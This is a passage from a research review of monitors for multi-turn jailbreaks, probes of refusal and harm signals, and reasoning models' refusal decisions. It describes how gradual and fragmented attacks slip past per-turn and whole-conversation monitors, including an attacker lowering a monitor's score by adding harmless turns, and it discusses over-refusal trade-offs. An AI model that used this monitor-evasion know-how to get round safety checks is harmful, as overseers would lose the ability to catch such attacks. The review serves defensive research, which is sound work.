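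| Source | Attacks | Caught | Benign conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 597 | 95.5% | 200 | 2.0% |
| SafeDialBench | 200 | 100% | none | – |
| Real chats | 166 | 55.3% | 634 | 5.4% |

Only 166 of the 963 test attacks come from real chats, so the combined figure is weak evidence about them. The false-positive rates are also inconsistent. The rates in the table imply about 38 false alarms among 834 benign conversations, or 4.6% rather than 2.4%.

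SafeDialBench has no benign conversations, so a classifier can score 100% on it by learning to recognise its style rather than the attacks. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of the training data, detection on it fell from 100% to zero.

Detection on real chats ranged from 47% to 71% overall, but only from 31% to 42% in chats of more than 20 turns. Part of the problem is that real attackers sent their first adversarial message earlier, about a quarter of the way through the conversation, compared with 81% of the way through in the generated attacks.

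The labels for the real chats come from an automatic moderation filter that judges each message separately. If every message in an attack looked harmless on its own, the conversation would be labelled benign. The test on real chats therefore can't show whether the method achieves its main purpose of finding hidden attacks.

The classifiers also don't work across models. When Kulkarni trained on the five numbers from one model and tested on another, the average F1 was about 50%, compared with 63% to 73% when training and testing used the same model. Even the higher scores are weak. If they were calculated per conversation, flagging every conversation in the test set would score about 70%. Anyone who uses this method has to collect labelled conversations for each model and retrain the classifier whenever the model changes.

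### Intent or a change of topic?

A large step could mean the user's purpose has changed, or only that the conversation has moved to a new subject. Someone planning a holiday may go from flights to vaccinations to a complaint about a hotel. The obvious control is a benign conversation that goes through the same topics as the attack. Kulkarni suggests subtracting the benign conversation's steps from the attack's, but leaves this to future work. The generated benign conversations share broad subjects with the attacks, which partly controls for topic, but they aren't matched turn by turn.

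Kulkarni offers one argument against the topic explanation. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into more interpretable features, produced about 65,000 features for Gemma. Removing the 1,000 most important ones from the classifier's input lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. I don't think this settles much, because many features can contain the same information and the remaining 64,000 may have made up for the loss. The steps are also differences between hidden states, which themselves represent content.

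The closest test of this question uses text instead of hidden states. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built a benchmark that pairs eight-turn attacks with benign conversations of the same topic and length. They converted the text to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how far each conversation moved from its opening. This distance separated attacks from benign conversations with an AUROC of 0.553, barely better than guessing. A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks also flagged 67% of the benign conversations.

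That average combines very different results for different kinds of attack. The AUROC was 0.99 for attacks that split a request into fragments and 1.00 for those that gradually wear down refusals. Someone collecting details about one person has little reason to change the subject, and for these attacks the AUROC was 0.00, meaning that every benign twin moved further than every attack.

Scores this extreme partly reflect the templates behind the conversations, and hidden states might do better than embeddings. The result still shows that movement can fail completely as a sign of intent. The text did contain evidence of intent, since GPT-4o-mini separated the two groups perfectly when it read the full transcripts.

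A path may also be long simply because the conversation is long. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik point out that in CoSafe, an older dataset, every attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so counting turns separates them perfectly. When Kulkarni removed the turn number from the classifier's input, detection improved by 1.2 percentage points, but this does not rule out length as an explanation, because total path still grows with every turn.

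A sudden jump may also mean that the model has switched from answering to refusing. Kulkarni reads the model's state at the last token after the chat markers, where Zhao and colleagues found that it mostly reflects whether the model will refuse.

A long path also doesn't have to lead toward harm. Kulkarni found that the size of the movement was consistent across attacks but its direction was not. This is compatible with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that the final reply in a gradual attack can look more benign than harmful.

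### The cost of checking every turn

Because Kulkarni's system needs only one turn above the threshold, false alarms add up over turns just as an attacker's successes add up over retries. With a false-alarm rate of p per turn, the rate over n independent turns is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, the chance that a harmless 20-turn conversation triggers an alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over 50 turns, it is about 39%. To keep that chance at 1% over 20 turns, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.05%.

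Real turns aren't independent, which usually makes the problem less severe. Kulkarni's classifier for Qwen flagged 2.0% of benign turns, and the test conversations average about eight user turns. If these false alarms were independent, they would have occurred in about 15% of benign conversations, far more than Kulkarni reports. Some probably cluster in the same conversations, and others may fall in the harmless early turns of attacks.

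But the false-alarm rate can also be higher than the formula suggests if the threshold was chosen on a different kind of input. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, chose thresholds using complete prompts, then applied them turn by turn. One text classifier flagged 100% of the benign conversations. A second method, which compares each text with typical harmful and benign examples, flagged 51.2% when it read only the current message and 22.0% when it read all the user's messages so far. The extra context also reduced the share of attacks it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%.

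One solution is to choose the threshold using whole conversations. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses a set of attacks, each labelled with the point by which the system should have stopped it. It then picks the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. With 99 attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop 90. The system then has at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack from the same source in time, averaged over the sets of attacks that could have been collected.

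This guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. The guarantee can also fail when attackers use methods that are missing from the calibration set, as it did in some of the tests.

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem set the threshold so that the system halted 5% of benign conversations, and counted an attack as missed if the system had not stopped it by the first malicious message. Their best versions missed 2% to 12% of generated attacks but 58% to 62% of attacks written by people. The system could read the first malicious message in this test, so recognising an attack before that message would be harder still. Some attacks may show few signs before the model starts its reply. In *TrajGuard* (2026), a study of monitors that score each token of the reply, the model's internal states for jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those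 for benign prompts until the model began to write.

Another solution is to require more than one suspicious turn. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a set of text rules that score a conversation by adding the weight of its most suspicious pattern to 0.45 times the share of turns that match a pattern. The rules block the conversation if the score reaches 0.7, so a weak pattern with a weight of 0.3 has to appear in about 89% of turns to trigger a block. They caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations, mostly role-play and creative writing. However, an attacker can lower the score by adding harmless turns, and harmless opening turns caused some of the misses.

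### Monitors that read only the text

A monitor can also follow the conversation without access to the model's hidden states. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) converts each user message to an embedding and feeds it to a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the conversation and updates it at every turn. This takes 19 milliseconds per turn because the network doesn't have to reprocess earlier messages.

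On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign chats, DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the benign chats. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best existing guard models. The comparison favours DeepContext somewhat, because its training data included other samples from some of the test sources. Albrethsen and colleagues work for Highflame, which developed DeepContext.

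More context didn't help the large guard models in the same test. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.51 on the last five turns and 0.42 on the whole conversation, perhaps because the harmless early turns diluted the evidence.

DeepContext raised its alarms after 4.24 turns on average, in attacks with a median length of seven. The data doesn't label when the harmful request arrived, so it doesn't show whether the alarms came before it. A detector can also get a lower average by missing difficult attacks. Qwen3Guard averaged only 3.12 turns but caught just 36% of the attacks.

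*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest text result, an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's. The classifier judges each conversation as a whole and can use later turns to interpret earlier ones, so this score also doesn't show what it could have detected halfway through.

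TRACE trains a model to write out a benign and an adversarial interpretation before each reply, which shows more clearly how suspicion builds up. Miah and colleagues found that, in attacks, the model noted signs of manipulation at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. The rate stayed near zero in benign conversations. The model allowed 97% of requests at turn 1 and declined 76% at turn 7. Many of the attacks may have become explicit by turn 7, so these results also don't show that the model recognised attacks early.

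The TRACE training data consists of text, so developers can reuse it for other models, which they can't do with Kulkarni's classifiers. The same training method lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%, almost the same result as on Llama-3.1-8B. The drawback is the extra reasoning before every reply, which averaged 251 tokens in benign conversations and 521 in attacks.

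None of these studies compares a trained conversation tracker with a hidden-state monitor on the same data. The nearest comparison is Kulkarni's test of a word-frequency classifier, which caught 95.1% of attacks in the mixed test set but flagged 58.6% of benign conversations. Hidden states clearly did better, but word frequencies are a weak baseline. Until someone runs DeepContext or a similar tracker on the same conversations, there is little reason to think that hidden states reveal an attack earlier than the text does.

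## When does the decision to refuse form while the model thinks and writes?

A model that answers without reasoning first has usually leaned toward refusing or complying by the first token of its reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so its decision has more time to change. For most requests, the outcome is largely predictable when that reasoning starts, but for a minority it depends on which chain of thought the model writes. Both kinds of model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

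### Models that answer at once

When a model writes no chain of thought, its first tokens begin the reply the user sees. These tokens are often an apology or an agreement, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that such a model therefore has to lean toward refusing or complying at the boundary between the prompt and the reply. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal appears at the end-of-turn token.

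The model's lean toward refusal is a probability. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to openings that lead to a refusal. Models usually pick each token at random according to such probabilities, so from exactly the same hidden state, this one will refuse about seven times in ten and otherwise comply. Even a perfect reading of that state could predict only the 70% chance of refusal.

### Does the chain of thought affect the outcome?

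Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this in four open reasoning models. Three are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating the output of a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. The 2,446 prompts range from clearly harmful to borderline, so that the models refuse some and answer others.

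The model wrote five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain. A judge that couldn't see the chain scored each of the 25 replies from 0 to 1. Refusals scored 0, and every other reply got the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness.

The test compares the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation among replies that share a chain. Suppose ten of the 25 replies comply fully and 15 refuse. The overall standard deviation is 0.49. If all ten compliant replies come from two of the chains, replies from the same chain always agree, and the average within chains is 0. If every chain leads to two compliant replies and three refusals, the average within chains is also 0.49, and knowing the chain doesn't help predict the reply.

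| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all replies | Standard deviation, same chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain lowers the spread in every model, and in GPT-OSS-20B it removes almost all of it.

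The averages somewhat overstate the effect. If one of the 25 replies complies, the overall standard deviation is 0.20, but the average within chains is 0.08 because four of the five chains show no variation. That is a 59% drop, even if the one compliant reply was due to chance. The drops of 38% to 49% in the distilled models could be due in good part to this bias, but the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for it to explain.

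Results from individual prompts are more convincing. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model refused in all ten further replies from each of three chains of thought, and fully complied in all ten from each of the other two. Such a clean split across 50 replies would almost never happen by chance, so the chain of thought clearly affects the outcome for at least some requests.

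A small spread across all 25 replies, however, doesn't prove that the decision was fixed before the model started reasoning. The model may reach the same conclusion through different reasoning each time.

### Where in the chain does the outcome settle?

To find the point where the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled the chains sentence by sentence:

1. They split a chain of thought into sentences.
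2. They gave the model the prompt alone, then the prompt with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on.
3. From each starting point, the model finished the reasoning and replied, ten times over.
4. They scored the replies. When the ten scores stop varying, the sentences so far have fixed the outcome.

They did this for 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains led to opposite outcomes while replies to the same chain agreed.

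In the distilled Llama model, the spread fell sharply near the start of the chain, often after a single sentence. Small differences in wording could change the scores greatly. In one case, two opening sentences restated the request in nearly the same terms but led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 replies each. Openings that described the request as coming from another person mostly led to refusals. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models learned from DeepSeek-R1.

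This is hard to call deliberation, because the model picks the first sentence of its chain of thought partly at random and the rest tends to follow from it. Similarly, when a model answers without reasoning first, the rest of its reply follows from an opening apology.

In GPT-OSS-20B the spread fell gradually over the whole chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its function, but the two models also differ in size and were tested on different prompts, each set drawn from that model's own unstable cases. The published examples for the distilled Llama model are openly harmful requests, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are borderline, such as a persuasive post against surrogacy. Decisions on borderline requests may take longer to settle in any model.

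### How much is settled before the reasoning starts?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that reasoning contributes much less than it appears to. They trained a probe on the hidden state of the first token in the chain of thought to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal. In four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 when measured separately on harmful and benign prompts, so it wasn't just distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones. The identity of the first token had little predictive value. When Ri and colleagues applied the probe to positions within the prompt, it predicted the outcome poorly until close to the end of the prompt, where it became much more accurate.

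They also cut chains short at 20%, 40% and so on of their length and sampled eight replies from each shortened chain. They measured disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse, so it is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split evenly. Disagreement averaged less than 0.2 at 20% of the chain. This shows that replies from the same starting point tend to agree with each other, but not that they agree with the reply the full chain would have produced. For example, if all eight refused at 20% and all eight complied at 100%, disagreement would be zero both times.

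Ri and colleagues tested this more directly by examining places where the text of the chain switches between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Only 15% to 34% of chains contained such a switch. They sampled 100 replies from just before and just after each switch, and found that 71% to 92% of the switches made no significant difference to the outcome. About three quarters came when at least 95% of replies already had the same outcome. When a switch mattered, it nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text implied.

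The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ri and colleagues average over thousands of prompts, most of which have a stable outcome, while Yamaguchi and colleagues resample only prompts where the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses. The averages are compatible with such cases. At its best threshold, the first-token probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally. Turning reasoning on or off changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Neither study checks whether the probe fails mainly on prompts with unstable outcomes.

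A refusal can also be predictable before the model has decided to refuse. If a request is plainly harmful, the model's early hidden state can predict a refusal because almost any chain of thought would end in one.

Some evidence from outside refusal suggests that reasoning can follow a choice instead of producing it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. When they steered the model's hidden states along the direction for that choice, the choice reversed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice.

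### A late drop in some reasoning models

Even a model that leans steadily toward refusal can lose that leaning just before it replies. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to score refusal at every token of the chain of thought. In reasoning models with weak safety training, the score rose while the model read and thought, stayed high, then fell abruptly at the markers that close the chain. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop, so the markers alone can't explain it.

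Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Switching off about 3% of the model's attention heads, chosen because they pushed the score down at that point, brought the attack success rate below 10%. Both results suggest that part of the model actively lowers the refusal signal once the reasoning is complete.

The probe may have learned to detect harm as much as refusal, because its refusal examples all came from harmful prompts and its other examples came from ordinary chats. The high score during the reasoning might then mean that the model represents the request as harmful, not that it was ever likely to refuse.

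### Concern during reading, refusal during writing

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tried to separate concern from refusal in how Gemma-3-27B handles medical requests. They used a verbalizer, a second model that describes hidden states in words, rather than a probe. It described the state of every token at layer 41 of 62, while Gemma read the request and while it wrote the reply. A language model that wasn't given the request then labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

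The test had 20 unsafe requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 benign clinical questions. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and answered six. While Gemma was reading, a safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 refused requests and for none of the benign questions. It also appeared for all six unsafe requests that Gemma answered, so it didn't predict a refusal.

Explicit refusal usually first appeared while the model was writing. It appeared during writing in all 14 refused requests and in none of the six answered ones. But in five of the 14 it had already appeared during reading, so it would be too strong to say that refusal forms only once the model writes. The difference between refused and answered requests during reading wasn't statistically significant, though with only six answered requests, even a large difference might not have been.

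These samples are very small. If the true rate of concern on benign questions were 10%, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing none in a sample of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the 11 out of 14 is roughly 52% to 92%. The unsafe requests were also blatant, and Hauke and colleagues expect the concern signal to flag harmless questions on sensitive subjects too often.

The verbalizer may also add its own knowledge to what it reads. A larger experiment in the same paper eases this concern somewhat. When hidden instructions told the model to leave diagnoses out of a patient summary, the verbalizer's descriptions revealed the manipulation in 49 of 50 cases, while the summaries revealed it in two. The verbalizer evidently picks up information that the reply lacks, but with one form of hidden drug promotion, its descriptions revealed the manipulation in only seven of 50 cases.

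### Why is recognised harm not always refused?

Asking models directly about a request also reveals the gap between recognising harm and refusing. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,902 harmful spoken requests, each with a video from the user's point of view. In separate questions, they asked what the user wanted to do and what harm could result. A request counted as understood if the model identified the action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for explaining who would be harmed, how and with what consequence.

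The models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. The published breakdown gives these rates for five of the models:

| Model | Requests understood | Refused if understood | Refused if not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 88% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 63% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47% | 30% | 18% |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 20% | 36% | 33% |

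The overall gap is partly due to Muse Spark, which understands the most requests and refuses the most. Without it, the figures would be about 40% and 23%. Understanding a request still goes with more refusals, but it is far from enough to ensure one, and Baichuan refuses at nearly the same rate whether or not it understands.

The separate questions prompt the model to look for harm, which the original request doesn't. A model could answer them correctly without having detected the harm when it replied, so hidden states are better evidence of whether it did. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip some layers, reports that for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe classified the hidden state at layer 20 as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In six cases, changing whether a later layer ran turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Though few, these cases show that the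 outcome can change after a probe can already detect harm.

Liu, He and colleagues find a similar gap on average in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). Reframing harmful requests to disguise them lowered refusals by 41%, but lowered the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. They conclude that later layers override a signal that is still present, but caution that a readable signal doesn't mean the model understands malicious intent.

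I put limited weight on the 6% because the probes learned to separate sexual prompts from descriptions of scenes at home. A probe could do well on that data by flagging anything that doesn't resemble a domestic scene, and it would then keep flagging a prompt under almost any change of framing. The count in *SafeDepth* is more useful because it is based on matching individual prompts to their answers.

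#### Too weak or too late

One explanation is that the signal is present but too weak to trigger a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared refusals in 23 languages without using jailbreaks. Three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Amharic. A harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages.

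However, the scores in the second group were lower overall. A uniform drop doesn't change the AUROC, but it means fewer harmful requests reach the level at which the model refuses. Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals by adding the direction to the hidden states, and they had to add more of it for languages with less training text.

This is good evidence that weak signals explain some failures, but the title overstates the result. Some requests still got answers after the researchers added the direction. They also read the states at the final token, where the signal may already reflect the decision to refuse. Balani and Panda's probe did little better than chance in Amharic once the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so recognition can fail too.

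Even when models detect harm, the signal can be modest. Kompella and Mahajan found that the average harmful and benign scores in Sarvam-30B were at most 0.95 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed.

The signal may also come too late. In successful persona and rewriting attacks, Chua and colleagues found that the refusal and harmfulness signals were both strong once the reply had begun, but the model kept writing. By then the model is continuing a text that includes its own harmful opening, which makes a harmful continuation more likely. A system that checks a drafted answer before releasing it could still use the late signal.

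In reasoning models, the chain of thought may also contain an argument for complying. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in reasoning, includes a category called "intent rationalization", in which the model settles on a charitable account of the user's purpose and treats it as grounds to comply. This differs from weighing competing principles, which can still end in a refusal. As with the justified tool calls, the charitable account may cause the compliance or only accompany it.

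#### Training the two signals together

If models recognise harm but fail to act on it, training them to produce both signals together should increase refusals of harmful requests without affecting harmless ones. Chua and colleagues tried this with a method called HARC. For each harmful training prompt, it adds the penalty:

max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

Here h is the cosine between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, r is the cosine between the state at the end-of-turn token and the refusal direction, and m is the target for both. For example, with a target of 0.3, a harmful prompt with h = 0.35 and r = 0.05 has a penalty of 0 + 0.25, so training pushes only r up. For harmless prompts, the penalty pushes both h and r down to zero or below. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions fitted on those tokens.

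The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is the average over four kinds of jailbreak, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused:

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
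| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC makes the models more selective about what they refuse, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes them refuse more of everything. HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, where attack success on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. This is consistent with HARC needing an existing harmfulness signal, since these requests produce very little of one. But HARC helped much more against the same attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where success fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

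The result gives some support to the idea of a missing link but doesn't prove it. The penalty has a separate term for each signal, and nothing in it makes refusal depend on harmfulness. HARC also strengthens the harmfulness signal and trains the model on written refusals, so better recognition could explain some of the gain. Training on the prompt alone or the reply alone lowered attack success about as much as training on both, which suggests that catching harm during writing wasn't essential in these tests. Chua and colleagues didn't test the method against attackers who know about it.

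Results from reasoning models suggest otherwise. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences meant to encourage reasoning about safety. A short reminder at the start of the chain of thought lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of benign prompts from 21.2% to 49.1%. Most of the other defences involved a similar trade-off. If the models already told harmful requests from harmless ones and only failed to act, a reminder should mostly affect the harmful ones. Ri and colleagues chose harder harmful prompts than those in the usual benchmarks, and the models may often fail to recognise the harm in such prompts.

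## Do these readings measure intent, or only words that go with harm?

Probes trained in the usual way mostly detect words and phrasing that tend to go with harm. Better training data lets them tell many harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, but they still detect only the purpose the text expresses, which a user can disguise. This affects every result about when a model recognises intent. If a probe reacts to the word "bomb", its score jumps when the word appears, but the model may have recognised the user's purpose earlier, later or not at all.

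### Near-perfect scores that fail on new data

In *False Sense of Security*, the best-known sceptical study, Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one benign dataset and one harmful one. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen prompts from the same two datasets.

They then tested the probes on other datasets. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. These are the results for two of the models, in percent correct:

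| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the probe flagged 5.4% of the benign Dolly prompts but only 0.5% of the harmful HarmBench prompts. If the threshold were merely too strict, the probe would still flag harmful prompts more often than benign ones, so it must have learned something other than harm. It may, for example, have learned to tell questions from instructions, since the two harmful training sets are mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions.

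A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur, did nearly as well as the probes on the original task. Its accuracy on prompts from its own training datasets was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%.

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified these prompts as benign only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on those rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently reacted to the phrasing of the requests. They also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that sound alarming.

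Choosing a different layer or kind of classifier didn't solve the problem. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested. They conclude that models understand harm but probes fail to extract this understanding. The comparison is incomplete, because the direct questions used the original datasets, not the rewrites.

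The study shows convincingly that these probes learned shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain, because every harmful training prompt came from one dataset and every benign one from another. A probe could therefore separate the two classes in training by learning to recognise the dataset.

### The candle and the bomb

An informal study posted on a forum makes the broader claim that a supposed danger direction mainly measures grammar. It used 20 sets of four sentences, each containing a harmful command, a harmless command, a harmful statement and a harmless statement. In nine models, grammatical form explained far more of the variation in scores than harmful content did (a partial eta squared of 0.64 against 0.08, where 1 is the maximum). The harmless version scored higher in 77% of the sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, a request for a tutorial on making a candle scored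 0.957, and the same request about a bomb scored 0.944.

The author found this direction by taking pairs of phrases that open a refusal or an agreement, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and finding the main axis along which their differences vary. Most other papers use a different direction. Zhao and colleagues compare the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 work on refusal prompted the forum study, also used a difference of means, according to *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025).

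The post is also inconsistent about what a high score means. In one place, a high score is supposed to trigger the model's safety mechanism. In another, it marks text that tends to precede compliance, in which case "candle" should score above "bomb".

The author also built a direction from matched pairs of harmful and harmless commands, and grammar still dominated (0.61 against 0.006). This result is more worrying because the method is closer to the usual one. But the author again used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average before looking for variation. That step may have removed the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, which is the signal the analysis was meant to find and which a difference of means keeps.

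### A user's wishes, read at an identical token

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) is the best reply to the sceptics, though it studies what kind of answer a user wants, not harmful purpose. The user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Only the opening clause, which conveys this wish, differs between the two conditions. Kwon reads the hidden state just after the message, where the model is about to reply, so the token at that point and the text immediately before it are identical in both conditions.

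An identical token doesn't by itself rule out a word detector, because attention carries information from the opening clause into every later state. Kwon therefore wrote each wish in eight different wordings, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Method | Accuracy on unseen wordings |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 48% |
| Probe, layer 6 | 74% |
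| Probe, layer 18 | 94% |
| Probe, layer 24 | 100% |
| Best probe with shuffled labels, same three layers | 61% |

The shuffled labels show how well a probe can do by chance when it has thousands of numbers and only 120 messages to learn from. The rise with depth also suggests that the model computes the distinction. When Kwon deliberately used wording that revealed the answer, the probe was perfect from the earliest layer tested.

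The result was the same in five other models. Accuracy was 99% in the base versions of two models, before any chat training, so the ability to represent this kind of wish seems to come from pretraining.

The messages asking for criticism contained an instruction and the others didn't, so the probe might have detected only the instruction. Kwon tested versions in which both kinds of message contained an instruction, and the probe's accuracy was still 90% to 100% in four models, compared with 69% for word counts. In another version, the user only implied the wish for criticism, for example by saying the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe's accuracy was 87% to 95%, compared with 65% for word counts.

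The models didn't always act on the user's wish. Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback to 35% of users who wanted recognition. Steering it along an intent direction lowered that to 2%, and none of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect. But steering also suppressed feedback that users had asked for, from 77% to 7% of replies in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. The direction that worked came from a later layer than the one where the probe did best, so the probe and the steering may not have used the same information.

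Word counts are an easy baseline to beat because a new wording shares few words with the old ones, even when its meaning is obvious. A classifier that uses text embeddings would be a harder test. The larger limitation is that attackers have a reason to hide what they want, unlike people who want praise. Kwon's results make it likely that models represent what users want when the text states or implies it, but they don't show that models infer a concealed harmful purpose.

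### Topic-matched pairs

To apply the same standard to harm, a study needs harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 such pairs, in which one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it. Schwarz fitted directions for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, then applied them unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs:

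| Method | AUROC, ordinary datasets | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in hidden states | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word and character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

The hidden states contain information that word counts don't. In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request scored above its harmless partner. But with thresholds chosen on the ordinary data, the directions flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

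An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and its partner scores 5. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because the harmless malware request outscores the harmful fraud request. A threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one about malware. The score in this example depends partly on purpose but more on how dangerous the topic is.

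Training the probe on the matched pairs raised its AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tested. But a classifier trained on word counts from the same pairs reached 0.955, and adding hidden states to the text features didn't measurably improve accuracy. Requests matched by topic still differ in wording, and some difference has to remain because a detector couldn't tell apart two requests with identical wording. The important test is whether the probe still works when the same purpose is expressed in new words.

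There is some evidence that these readings can measure more than words that go with harm. Schwarz fitted another kind of direction on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, adjusting for how much the states normally vary. This direction was not trained on any matched pairs, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to come from narrow training data and simple fitting methods. This test still concerns the purpose a request expresses, and Schwarz makes no claim about what the user privately intends.

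### Identical read positions

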